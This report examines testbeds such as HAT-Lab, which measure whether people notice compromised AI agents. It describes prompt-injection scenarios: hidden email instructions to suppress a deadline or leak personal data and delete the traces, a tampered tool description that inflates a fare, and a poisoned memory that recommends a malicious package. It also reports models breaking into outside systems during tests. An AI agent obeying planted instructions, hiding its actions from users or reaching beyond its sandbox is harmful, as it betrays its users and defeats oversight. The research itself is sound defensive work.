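# Testing how people cope with compromised AI agents: how human-centred security testbeds and their simulated workplaces are built

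## Why agent security tests need human participants

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that reads material, uses tools and carries out tasks for a user. Most security research on agents tests whether an attacker can make one misbehave. Researchers use human-centred security testbeds, which consist of software, tasks and procedures, to study whether the person using the agent notices the misbehaviour. Participants do ordinary office work, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with help from an agent that the researchers have arranged to go wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) described one such testbed, HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), and tested 303 people in it, most of whom reported nothing wrong.

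### One job, with and without an attack

Suppose a user asks an agent whether any urgent email has come in. The agent's language model makes a plan and calls a tool that lists the messages in the inbox. The agent reads the text that the tool returns, a step that Li and colleagues call perception, and what it has read goes into memory. Short-term memory is the text that the model can take into account at once, and many agents also have a long-term store that they can search later. The model then chooses its next step, perhaps opening two messages in full or marking a newsletter as read, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Finally, the agent writes a short report, which is often all the user reads.

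*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a fake marketing email contains hidden instructions for the agent. They tell it to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary. The agent does both, so the user gets a tidy summary and misses the deadline.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of its user's request (*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, 2026). The attacker doesn't need access to the agent itself. Such attacks already occur outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to get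 agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

An agent is compromised when somebody has tampered with its inputs, memory or tools so that it works against its user. An attacker can tamper with the inputs through prompt injection, plant a false document in the agent's long-term memory, or rewrite the description the agent uses to learn what a tool does. Li and colleagues use the term "agent-mediated deception" for deceiving a person through a compromised agent that the person trusts.

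### Why attack rates are not enough

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike most security tests, the competition generally required a successful attack to stay hidden as well. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a second automated judge scored the agent's final reply for signs of the attack.

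But nobody who wanted their email sorted read those replies. A real user might do worse than the judge by skimming, or better by remembering that a contract was due on Friday and wondering why the summary left it out. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a set of attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen, has the same gap. It acknowledges that its tests assume users delegate without watching, although in practice users may see the malicious message and step in.

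Whether an attack changes what the agent does and whether the user then stops the harm are separate matters, and the harm depends on both:

*chance of harm = chance that the agent is compromised × chance that the user misses it, given that the agent is compromised*

Harm from a compromised agent depends partly on whether its users notice the compromise. In a hypothetical example, attackers compromise one product in 2 of every 100 jobs, and its users miss 95% of those cases. Attackers compromise a second product in 6 of every 100 jobs, and its users miss 25%. An attack benchmark would rate the first product three times safer, but its users come to harm in 19 jobs per thousand, against 15 for the second. Running the benchmark on more attacks or more models will not help, because it does not measure how often people miss a compromise.

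The chance that a person misses an agent's fault depends on what caused the fault. The email in the example both redirected the agent and hid the evidence, so the same text made the fault more likely to happen and more likely to be missed. A miss rate from a setting where the faults were accidental and easy to see could be badly wrong.

The second factor, the chance that the user "misses it", has to mean the chance that the user fails to notice in time to do something that works. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, counts 60 cases out of 695 in which the failure was visible but the user had no real opportunity to stop the action before it took effect. In another 42, the user recognised the problem and tried to stop the agent or take over, but this did not restore control. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the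 effects of a coding agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces, so a developer could review every line and still not learn that the agent had sent a file somewhere.

Published results don't yet justify treating the first factor as zero and ignoring the second. Defences have improved quickly. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that the attack success rate in one evaluation without safeguards was 3.70% for its model Claude Opus 5, down from 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. In tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks failed in all 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are treated as independent draws, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Attackers also adapt, and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports average compromise rates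 above 90% on two agent interfaces. These results come from different agents and attacks, so they don't contradict each other, but they leave the first factor almost anywhere between zero and one. Even a low rate matters when attackers can easily try again. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Agent products in use today depend heavily on their users for security. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 of them in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that every one gives a person a role in security. Fifteen ask the user to approve individual actions while the agent runs, and 16 let the user limit what the agent can access. They complain that security research routinely assumes a "perfect user" who reads every warning and never clicks "allow" out of fatigue. They also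 take the agreement among products as evidence that human control is the more reliable foundation for security, which seems too strong. A company might add an approval button because it is cheap or because it shifts responsibility to the customer.

Those buttons have a poor record. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and finds that the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command without revealing what it would do. Because the reports are a selected sample of things that went wrong, they can't show how often users miss a harmful action, but they suggest that testers can't assume this is rare.

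### Delegation and phishing

Li and colleagues argue that miss rates from research on phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money, are a poor guide to how often people will miss a compromised agent, for two reasons. First, people have some cause to suspect a phishing message because they didn't ask for it, whereas they did ask for the agent's report. The user is like a manager who has delegated a task, and they say the question in the user's mind shifts from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?" Second, a phisher has to persuade the person directly, while an attacker who compromises an agent can deceive the person through something they already rely on.

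The HAT-Lab experiment doesn't test this hypothesis directly, because every participant worked with an agent and nobody met the same deception as a plain message. People might also notice little simply because the deception offers few clues. A phishing email contains clues such as an odd sender address, but a summary with one item left out may contain none. Even users asking "Is this safe?" with full attention would then miss the omission.

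To separate the two explanations, a study would have to keep the deception the same and change only how it reaches the person. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes fairly close. Its participants used websites designed to steer visitors into choices against their interest. Each person did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent, without knowing that the study was about manipulation. They oversaw the agent by watching a playback of its work and skipping ahead to signal disagreement, which is much more passive than using an agent for one's own job. The manipulation also came from the websites rather than from a compromised agent.

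### Automation bias and the worn-out overseer

The "Is this done?" hypothesis builds on an older idea, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. For example, a recruiter might forward an agent's ranking of candidates without opening any of their CVs.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with no attacker involved. In the study, 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions stated that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5, so they were usually sure of the faulty code they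 submitted. Automation bias is a plausible explanation, but some defects were also hard, with success rates ranging from 8% to 75% across tasks. The study had no comparison group reviewing the same code from a human colleague, so it cannot show what share of the misses came from trust in automation.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the stronger claim that using agents weakens the abilities that oversight needs. Users have to pursue a goal while supervising an agent that produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them. Repeated requests for approval lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop checking closely what they approve. Over a longer period, people who no longer do the work lose the skill to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues take this last point from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony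 of automation", in which the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails. They also describe a feedback loop that arises if developers train agents on users' approvals, because tired users approve whatever reads smoothly and the training then favours such output.

The main objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt, and some evidence suggests they may. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, more often turned on automatic approval but also more often interrupted the agent, so they may have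 been supervising it differently rather than less.

The short-term part of the argument has some experimental support. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those eleven tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is unreliable, but its direction fits the idea that alertness fades quickly once the agent works correctly. The result also suggests that the two factors in the product are linked. An agent that rarely fails gives its users few reminders to check, so a lower compromise rate could bring a higher miss rate.

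One remedy that Mitchell and colleagues list is to plant known errors in an agent's output during real work and see whether the overseer catches them. A testbed does the same in a simulated workplace, where nobody loses a job or is misdiagnosed if the overseer misses an error.

### What can go wrong with the test itself

Putting people into a security test brings in difficulties that an attack benchmark mostly avoids. Researchers sort them under three kinds of validity.

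Internal validity is the extent to which a result is due to what the researchers varied rather than something else. Dissanayake and colleagues examined whether seeing a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. Overall, participants caught about 39% of silent defects before seeing a visible failure and 40% after. But the tasks came at different points in the sequence and differed greatly in difficulty, so, as the researchers acknowledge, this comparison cannot cleanly separate the effect of the visible failure from the effect of the task.

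A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures what it is named after. HAT-Lab's "risk perception rate" depends on asking participants whether they noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and it counts "Unsure" as noticing. A participant who found a cover letter clumsy but didn't suspect an attack can therefore count as having perceived a risk.

Ecological validity is how closely behaviour in a study matches behaviour in the real setting. A HAT-Lab participant who plays a hiring manager and picks the wrong candidate will never have to work with that person, which could make participants more careless than real managers. Knowing that researchers are recording them could equally make participants more careful, leading them to check things they would normally accept without checking.

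## The software of a testbed and how a session runs

HAT-Lab has four pieces of software: the screen the participant works on, a layer that plants faults, a backend that runs the agents, and a log. In its email scenario, the agent does harm and then removes the traces, which shows why a testbed needs all four.

### One participant's session

Li and colleagues divided their nine scenarios into three blocks of three, and each participant worked through one block in a session of about 40 minutes. In the first five to eight minutes, participants gave consent, answered questions about their background and their trust in AI, and watched a tutorial that encouraged them to concentrate on the work. The researchers also randomly assigned each participant one of three kinds of security warning: a single notice at the start, a small reminder with every agent response, or a dialog that interrupted them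 when the agent produced something suspicious. The researchers could time this dialog exactly because they knew where the fault was, whereas a real product would first have to detect the attack.

She then has 20 to 25 minutes for her three tasks. A card on the screen gives her a role and a goal, in this case reviewing and answering email, without mentioning security. She has a chat window for talking to the agent and a working webmail client where she can read the inbox herself. Other scenarios supply CVs as PDF files or a complete code repository. A participant can only catch an agent's fault if she has something to compare its answer with, so anything the researchers leave off the screen reduces the number of people who could notice.

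One message in her inbox comes from the attacker. It tells the agent to collect personal details from her other messages, send them to the attacker in a reply, and delete both the original message and the reply. The fault layer plants this message before the participant arrives. In other scenarios, it plants a tampered memory or tool description instead. The attack starts only when she gives the agent a task, so the harm happens while the agent is doing work she requested.

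Li and colleagues built the backend on LangChain, a software library for making agents. The backend creates a new agent for each participant in each task, with its own history and memory. Without this separation, one person's session would change the next person's. A second participant might open an inbox from which the agent had already deleted the attacker's message, or work with an agent that still remembered the attack. One scenario depends on a deliberate leak, in which the agent carries health information from a medical appointment into a flight booking, so the software has to keep the agent's memory between those two jobs but nowhere else.

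The log records the participant's messages and the agent's replies, the participant's clicks and their times, the model's traces (its input and output text, including its reasoning), and backend events such as tool calls. In the email task, the chat window may show only that the agent has dealt with the inbox, while the tool calls show a reply to an outsider followed by two deletions. By matching the tool calls with the clicks, a researcher can tell whether the participant had opened the attacker's message, and so seen the evidence, before it disappeared. A questionnaire can't establish this reliably, yet HAT-Lab's two main measures of noticing both come from questionnaires.

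Those questions take up the last 10 to 12 minutes. For each scenario, participants say whether anything seemed unusual. Later on the same form, they learn what the manipulation was and say how severe they consider it. Li and colleagues report that the questions about noticing come after all three tasks. This order matters because a participant who read the disclosure after her first task would watch for manipulation in the second.

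### Making sure the fault happens

A participant who reports nothing unusual may have missed the fault, or there may have been no fault to notice because the agent ignored the planted instructions. Researchers make the second case less likely partly by placing the tampering where the agent is bound to encounter it. In HAT-Lab's scenario about adding a software library, for example, the false developer guide is already in the agent's knowledge base when the participant asks her question.

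Li and colleagues also rehearsed the scenarios before the study, running each of the nine ten times on each of six models and counting how often the intended manipulation occurred. GPT-4o had the highest rate, 98.9% (89 of 90 runs), and they chose it for the study partly for that reason. The other five models ranged from 93.3% to 96.7%. The published figures of 96.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 93.8% for DeepSeek-V3 don't correspond to any whole number of successes out of 90, so some runs are probably missing from those counts.

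Li and colleagues describe the shortfall from 100% as intentional, because it preserves the natural randomness of a language model. This is hard to accept. Randomness in the agent's wording may make a session more lifelike, but if the fault never happens, the participant has nothing to notice, and their silence still counts as a miss unless somebody checks the log.

Ten runs per scenario are also few. Even if a fault works in all ten, its true failure rate could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Participants also write their own requests, which probably vary more than the researchers' rehearsals did. Missing faults would change HAT-Lab's main result only slightly. Under the weakest warning, 8.6% of participants perceived a risk. If 6% of encounters had contained no fault, and nobody had reported one in them, the corrected figure would be 9.1%. Missing faults could affect comparisons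 between scenarios more. If a fault appeared in only three-quarters of sessions, its scenario's rate of noticing would look a quarter lower than it really was.

When a fault does appear, participants must also believe it is genuine. *SusBench* (2025), a study of manipulative design, planted pop-ups and promotional offers in shopping websites and interviewed its 29 participants before revealing the study's purpose. Twenty-five believed the material came from the websites, while four suspected the researchers. HAT-Lab's checks covered how realistic the tasks were, but not whether the faults seemed genuine. Asking this would help researchers interpret participants' behaviour, since someone who thinks an odd result is part of the experiment may carry on with the task without objecting.

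### What the similarity score shows

HAT-Lab's participants all worked with GPT-4o, so Li and colleagues wanted evidence that their findings would hold for other models. They ran the six models on untampered versions of the scenarios and compared the outputs in pairs using COMET, a program designed to score machine translations as a human judge would. The average score was 0.80, compared with 0.83 for sentence pairs with very similar meanings and 0.54 for dissimilar pairs. The models therefore wrote much the same things when nothing was wrong, although agreement was closer in the travel scenario (0.91) than in the medical one (0.73). The comparison is imperfect because the reference scores come from single sentences, while the agents wrote letters and reports.

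Li and colleagues infer that their results reflect human psychology rather than the quirks of one model. The score can't support this, mainly because it comes from agents that were working normally, while the participants met compromised ones. Models can differ a lot once they are compromised. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, when an agent took the harmful action, its final reply also passed the automated check for concealment about 53% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. Users of these two agents could therefore have very different chances of noticing an attack, even if the agents' summaries were interchangeable when both were working normally.

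A similarity score also gives little weight to details that may determine whether people notice a compromise. Two medical reports that differ only in a patient's depression score would probably be rated nearly identical, although the difference would matter to a doctor. A direct test would be to give people the same compromised scenario on two models and compare how many notice. HAT-Lab's backend lets researchers change the model by editing a configuration file, so this experiment would mostly require participants' time.

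### When newer models resist the fault

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a fault that worked on it nearly every time may fail on the models people use now. The rehearsal figures from HAT-Lab can't be compared with the competition's much lower success rates, because those include all the competitors' failed attempts. A second experiment by Dziemian and colleagues is more relevant to testbeds. They took 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded at least once and ran them again on 15 models. Only 2.5% of the attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some attacks failed even when repeated on the model where they had first succeeded. A researcher who copies a published attack into a testbed should therefore expect many encounters in which the fault doesn't occur.

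Attacks found on resistant models transfer better to other models. The 44 attacks in this collection that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* also found that web pages that compromised one agent tended to work on others. So researchers with enough time can probably still get an attack to work on many current models. They would then have to keep it working on a product in everyday use, and repeat the effort whenever the model changed.

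Keeping the old model avoids that work, but participants who use better agents every day may find the old one clumsy and distrust it for reasons unrelated to the attack. Researchers could instead run the study on a new model and discard the encounters in which the fault failed, but this can bias the result. If careful participants write more precise requests, and precise requests keep the agent on task, discarding those encounters removes careful people from the sample.

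For a study of whether people notice a compromised agent, it is usually better to simulate the compromise than to rely on a real attack. The researchers control the backend, so they can tell the agent in its set-up instructions to behave as a compromised agent would, or change its output before it reaches the screen. Such a study estimates the miss rate for an agent that is already compromised, so it doesn't matter whether a real attacker could have compromised this particular model. Researchers who write the fault themselves could make it too obvious or too well hidden, so they should copy the behaviour of agents in successful attacks. A model with strong safety training may refuse to mislead its user, even when the researchers instruct it to. In that case, their remaining option is to prepare the agent's words in advance.

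### Live, scripted and recorded agents

A live agent, such as HAT-Lab's, produces its answers during the session. The participant can ask it why it recommended one candidate over another, give it a second task, or tell it to try again. People check agents in these ways in practice, so a study of who checks and how needs to allow them. However, no two participants see exactly the same thing. One may get a confident explanation of the faulty result and another a hesitant one, which could affect whether they notice the fault.

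Researchers decide beforehand what a scripted agent will do and say at each step. This suits experiments in which the fault should be identical in every group, such as a comparison of two warnings. If a participant asks something the script does not cover, a vague stock reply might make her suspicious of an otherwise convincing fault, or make the product seem broken. Researchers can avoid this by replacing free typing with a few buttons, but then they cannot observe what she would have thought to ask.

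Partial scripting is a useful compromise. Dziemian and colleagues started each scenario from a conversation written in advance, and in some scenarios the tools returned prepared results. Only the agent's last turn was live. A study with participants could instead show everyone the same prepared faulty answer and then let a live model take over. People would be free to question the answer, although the live model might reveal the error as soon as somebody asked.

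Recorded output gives researchers the most control. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) used it in an early study of how well people oversee an agent's handling of private information. Each participant read invented background data for one of six situations, such as answering a message from their mother about work or posting on Facebook as a therapist, and wrote a response. The survey page blocked copying and pasting to discourage people from using a chatbot. Participants then read a response that an agent had generated earlier from the same data, and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's, or thought both were good.

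Every stored reply disclosed all the items on a list of sensitive details for its situation, for example confidential plans at the participant's company. No attacker was involved, since the agents had made these disclosures by themselves. The survey didn't mention privacy until participants had made their choice. It then pointed out each disclosure and asked how harmful it would be, which allowed Zhang and colleagues to judge people by their own standards:

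*leakage = items disclosed that the participant rated harmful ÷ all listed items that the participant rated harmful*

Zhang and colleagues collected 467 responses and kept 300, after removing people who had rushed, who couldn't relate to the situation, or whose written answers were irrelevant or contradicted their choices. Average leakage was 15.7% in the replies that people wrote themselves. In the replies they chose, it was 55.0% if "both are good" counts as accepting the agent's reply, and 38.4% if only a clear preference for the agent's reply counts. 48.0% of people preferred the agent's reply or thought both were good. The researchers identified a group of 85 people (28.3%) who rejected the agent's reply and gave privacy as a reason. Most of the others based their choice on things like tone and wording, so some of them avoided the leak by luck.

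The size of the increase depends heavily on which recordings were chosen. Because each stored reply disclosed everything on its list, anyone who accepted it and considered even one item harmful had a leakage of 100%. The study therefore measures how readily people accept a leaky reply, not how often agents produce one. Participants also rated the harm after the survey had drawn their attention to it, so some may have objected to disclosures they wouldn't otherwise have minded.

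The missing interaction could bias the result in either direction. A person who likes most of an agent's email can normally delete the one sentence that says too much, but these participants had to accept or reject the whole reply, which would make oversight look worse than it is. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, writing a reply first probably made people think harder about the situation than they would have if they had handed the job to the agent. The study is also weak evidence about delegation, because participants had already written their own reply before they saw the agent's.

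Recordings are enough to test whether people accept a bad result, and they guarantee that the bad result appears. They can't show whether someone would have looked in the inbox, asked the agent a question, or stopped it halfway. Studying those behaviours requires a live agent, and someone then has to confirm from the log that the fault occurred in each encounter.

### Building on a general experiment platform

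A research group doesn't have to write all this software itself. Li and colleagues distribute HAT-Lab as a Docker container, a package that contains a program and everything it needs to run. They say it requires at least a four-core processor and 8 GB of memory. General platforms for experiments with people and AI can also handle consent pages, random assignment and questionnaires, but they were not made for studying attacks.

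Deliberate Lab (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source platform for live group experiments. Researchers created 597 experiments on its public version in a year, with 9,195 participant entries. It puts language models into a group chat with people, connects to the recruitment site Prolific, and lets researchers watch a participant's screen and inspect each call to a model. Its agents work in text and speak only in response to others. They have no inbox or files, so a security study would have to build the simulated workplace and the agent's tools as well as the faults. Researchers can also edit an agent's instructions while an experiment is running, which helps with debugging. A security study would need to lock the instructions once recruitment began, because otherwise participants in the same condition could get agents with different instructions.

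*From SERPs to Agents* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2026) describes UXLab, which keeps the participant's screen the same while switching the system behind it, a feature that happens to suit security research. It can also vary the order in which each person meets the systems. A researcher could connect a clean agent and a compromised one to the same screen and measure how often people report a problem when there is none. HAT-Lab lacks this comparison because all its scenarios contain a fault. However, UXLab manages a study around a prototype that researchers must already have built, so they would need to supply the mail client, the agent with its tools, and probably a record of what the agent did internally. Zerhoudi and Granitzer set up their demonstration in less than two hours, but it had only eight participants and compared two ways of searching for information.

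Pairit (Ju and Aral, 2026) is the platform that comes closest to supplying a working agent. Its agents can edit a document they share with the participant, and the platform records the changes keystroke by keystroke, along with the model's name, settings, instructions and raw output. The whole experiment is in one text file, which another laboratory can read and run. The file can give an agent different instructions depending on the participant's condition, so a researcher could make the agent work against a random half of the participants without writing a new program. Researchers would still need extra software to tamper with an agent's long-term memory or a tool's description, or to simulate an inbox, though they could build a simple inbox as a custom page. Ju and Aral, who co-founded the company that runs Pairit, compare it favourably with five other platforms.

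Ju and Aral also warn that repeating a study may require the same version of a commercial model, which other laboratories may no longer be able to get. This is a particular problem for security studies, because a small improvement in a model's resistance to attack could remove the fault being studied, even if the updated model could still write a good advertisement with a human partner. Publishing the recorded outputs along with the configuration would at least let others show the same faults to new participants.

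On any of these platforms, researchers would have to add a way to plant the fault, a check that it appeared in each encounter, and a reset for every simulated service. If the participant only needs to judge a finished document, these additions to Pairit would be modest. A study with a mail client, a knowledge base and several tools would probably do better to start from HAT-Lab.

### Closing the testbed off

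Agents that can send messages and run code need an environment from which they can't reach real systems. In September 2026 Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recommends checking every route to the internet before a test and monitoring the logs while it runs.

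HAT-Lab's separation of sessions keeps one participant's history away from another's, but doesn't by itself stop an agent from contacting the outside world. A testbed that uses a commercial model can't disconnect completely, because it has to reach the provider's servers. It can allow that one connection and block the rest, and it can restrict its mail client to delivering messages to other simulated accounts.

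The participant's own computer is harder to protect. In one HAT-Lab scenario, the agent recommends a malicious software package, and a conscientious programmer might copy the installation command and try it on a laptop that the researchers don't control. The researchers should therefore register the package name themselves and publish a harmless package under it, since a real attacker could register an unclaimed name.

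## Turning an attack into a believable work task

An attack benchmark can make do with a task, a place to plant instructions and a test of whether the agent obeyed them, which is roughly how Dziemian and colleagues specified the scenarios in their competition. A scenario for human participants also needs a reason for them to do the work and some means of discovering that the agent has done it wrong. Researchers can build one in seven steps, illustrated here with a simplified version of HAT-Lab's travel scenario and its two fictional ride companies, QuickRide and MetroHail:

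1. Choose a role and a goal. The participant is an office assistant who must book the cheaper ride to the airport.
2. Fix the correct result. MetroHail is cheaper, so the participant should book MetroHail.
3. Make the materials, which here are a task card, an itinerary, a chat window and the two ride services.
4. Choose where the fault enters. QuickRide's description of its own tool tells the agent to overstate MetroHail's fare.
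5. Decide what evidence of the fault the participant can reach, such as a page where MetroHail lists its fares.
6. Estimate the cost of checking. Opening that page might take 20 seconds.
7. Pilot the scenario on agents and on people, with the fault and without it.

Step 5 is easy to forget, because a scenario that lacks it still appears to run perfectly.

### Goals, results and materials

The goal should lead participants to the fault without mentioning it. In *SusBench*, participants shopped on real websites that the researchers had altered. The researchers put every manipulation on a page that people had to visit to finish the task, so some instructions told shoppers to open a product's detail page. Participants responded to 96.5% of the manipulations. The figure fell short of 100% partly because people sometimes ignored the instruction and added a product to their basket straight from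 the search results.

Researchers have to define success at the job separately from success at avoiding the fault. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) contains 700 web tasks with manipulative designs, such as buying a bouquet for under $30 on a site where premium shipping is already selected. On the 600 tasks set in artificial websites, people reached the goal in 81% of attempts and fell for the manipulation in 31%. These figures add up to 112%, so people did both in at least 12% of attempts, for instance by ordering the right flowers with shipping they didn't want. A HAT-Lab participant can likewise send excellent replies to every email while the agent leaks personal details in the background.

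In HAT-Lab's secretary scenario, the correct result is debatable. The agent takes the traveller's recent heart surgery from the medical appointment and enters it in the "special requests" field of the flight booking. Li and colleagues count this as a leak because the user did not explicitly consent. But some travellers would want their airline to know about recent heart surgery, so a participant who notices the entry and leaves it may have made a sensible decision. The task card could include a note that the traveller wants to keep health matters private, but this would point participants to the fault. A detail with no bearing on flying, such as the result of a test for a sexually transmitted infection, would be better.

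Checking the materials takes more work than writing them. *SusBench* used a language model to draft the code for each manipulation. This could take minutes, but designing and testing a good manipulation took about half an hour. Cuvin and colleagues also generated their artificial tasks with language models, then discarded almost 70% of them after human checkers looked for manipulations that didn't work, impossible tasks, and duplicates. *SusBench* also used relative dates such as "next Sunday" so that its tasks would not expire.

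Invented companies let researchers control what participants know, since nobody has a sense of what MetroHail normally charges. They also remove a defence that people have in real life, where a regular customer of a ride company might notice a fare $10 too high without checking anything.

### Three entry points

Li and colleagues group faults by three things that users trust an agent to do: work from genuine information (perception), keep track of earlier work correctly (memory) and use its tools faithfully (action). A fault can enter through what the agent reads, what it remembers or how its tools are described.

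The travel scenario relies on a tampered description of the QuickRide tool, whose program can be entirely sound. Tool descriptions are in ordinary language, and the tool's supplier can usually write them. The agent reads QuickRide's description while planning, treats the extra instruction as part of how the tool works, and applies it to MetroHail's fare.

HAT-Lab has five scenarios for perception, three for memory and one for action. Li and colleagues chose this split to reflect real-world threats, which they judged from the academic literature. That literature is an uncertain guide to what attackers do, because it partly reflects what researchers find convenient to study. The split also makes the entry points hard to compare. Since action has only one scenario, a task about fares, researchers can't tell whether people are responding to the tampered tool descriptions or to the task itself.

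Two of the memory scenarios also fit their category poorly. The mail attack arrives in a message that the agent reads, so by its point of entry it belongs with the perception attacks. Li and colleagues class it as manipulation of the agent's internal state, although the messages the agent deletes are in the mailbox. The secretary scenario needs no attacker because the agent causes the leak by failing to keep two jobs apart. Strictly speaking, it tests an accidental fault rather than a compromised agent.

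To compare entry points, researchers could keep the task and the wrong answer the same. MetroHail's inflated fare could come from a tampered web page, a false note in the agent's memory or QuickRide's tool description. The agent's reply could be identical in all three versions, so participants could tell them apart only by the evidence each attack left elsewhere. Some of that evidence would be easier to check, because anyone can open a web page but few users ever see a tool description.

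### When there is nothing to notice

Suppose the two rides have these fares:

| Company | True fare | Fare the agent reports |
|---|---:|---:|
| QuickRide | $31 | $31 |
| MetroHail | $24 | $34 |

The agent recommends QuickRide as $3 cheaper, when it is really $7 more expensive. Adding $10 to MetroHail's fare reverses the ranking only because MetroHail is really less than $10 cheaper. If QuickRide cost $36, MetroHail would still look cheaper at $34, and the participant would make the right choice despite the fault. If MetroHail were already more expensive, the tampering would exaggerate the difference without changing the choice. The researchers therefore have to account for the size of the tampering when they set the fares, or some encounters will contain a fault that does no harm.

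Now imagine a clean trial, meaning a session with no planted fault, in which MetroHail really does charge $34. The agent gives the same two fares and the same recommendation. If the participant has no other source of prices, the two sessions look identical, and even the most suspicious person can't treat them differently except by luck. It follows that:

*chance of reporting a problem when the fare is false = chance of reporting a problem when the same fare is true*

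A participant can detect the fault only if something they can do, such as opening a page or asking a question, would turn out differently in the tampered session than in the untampered one. Otherwise, a participant's failure to report a problem is not evidence about their vigilance, and one who does report a problem may just be suspicious by nature.

Li and colleagues describe no independent source of fares in their travel scenario. A participant could have asked the agent how it arrived at MetroHail's price, but a live agent's answer might reveal the added $10 in one session and repeat the false total in the next. MetroHail's own fare page would be more reliable and more realistic, since a real traveller could open the company's app.

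Cuvin and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with websites that act without telling the visitor. They required that people be able to avoid every manipulation and still complete the task. They also made the unwanted result conflict clearly with what the person probably intended, for example by adding a vase to an order for flowers. A shopper can see the vase in the basket, but an inflated fare has no visible sign, so the travel scenario needs a second price for comparison.

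### The email that disappears

In HAT-Lab's mail scenario, the agent deletes the evidence of its own leak, so whether participants can notice depends on when they read the inbox. A participant who reads it first may remember a strange message and later find it gone, but one who starts by asking the agent to deal with the inbox sees only what remains and cannot tell whether the agent has deleted anything.

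Suppose that 40 of 100 participants open the attacker's message before the agent deletes it, and 10 of those 40 report a problem. The overall rate of noticing is 10%, but it is 25% among people who had a chance to notice. Researchers could calculate both rates from HAT-Lab's log of clicks and tool calls. They couldn't assume that 25% of the other 60 people would have noticed if they had opened the message, because people who read their email before delegating it may be more careful in general.

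Researchers could give every participant a chance to notice the attack by leaving traces that ordinary mail software might keep, such as a copy in the deleted-items folder or a record of sent messages. Li and colleagues mention no such traces and say the attack is meant to erase them all. An attack that leaves no traces is still worth studying, but the result concerns the software more than the user. It suggests that the mail program should keep a record the agent can't delete, or ask the user before the agent sends anything to a stranger.

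### Evidence and effort in the nine scenarios

The tasks, entry points and harms in the table below come from Li and colleagues. The last two columns are this report's analysis, based on their scenario descriptions. Li and colleagues did not measure the available evidence or the effort of checking it.

| Task | Entry point | Harm | Evidence within reach (own analysis) | Effort of checking (own analysis) |
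|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Reading: job advertisement | Odd spelling spoils a letter | The letter itself | Low: read it |
| Choose a candidate | Reading: a CV | The wrong candidate ranks first | The CVs and the job description | Moderate: compare several documents |
| Write a medical report | Reading: depression questionnaire | The report overstates the patient's risk | The patient's answers | Low to moderate: add up nine scores |
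| Assess a candidate's code | Reading: comments in the code | A flawed verdict on quality and security | The code | High: review it independently |
| Answer a question with sources | Reading: web page | The agent stops searching and invents citations | Whether the cited sources exist | Moderate: look up each one |
| Get advice on a software library | Memory: false developer guide | The agent recommends a malicious package | The official package's name, outside the testbed | Low, for someone who thinks of looking |
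| Book an appointment and a flight | Memory: details carried between jobs | Health information enters the flight booking | The special-requests field, if the participant can see it | Low if visible, otherwise impossible |
| Review and answer email | Memory, although the attack arrives by email | Personal details leak and the traces disappear | The attacker's message, before its deletion | Moderate before deletion, perhaps impossible afterwards |
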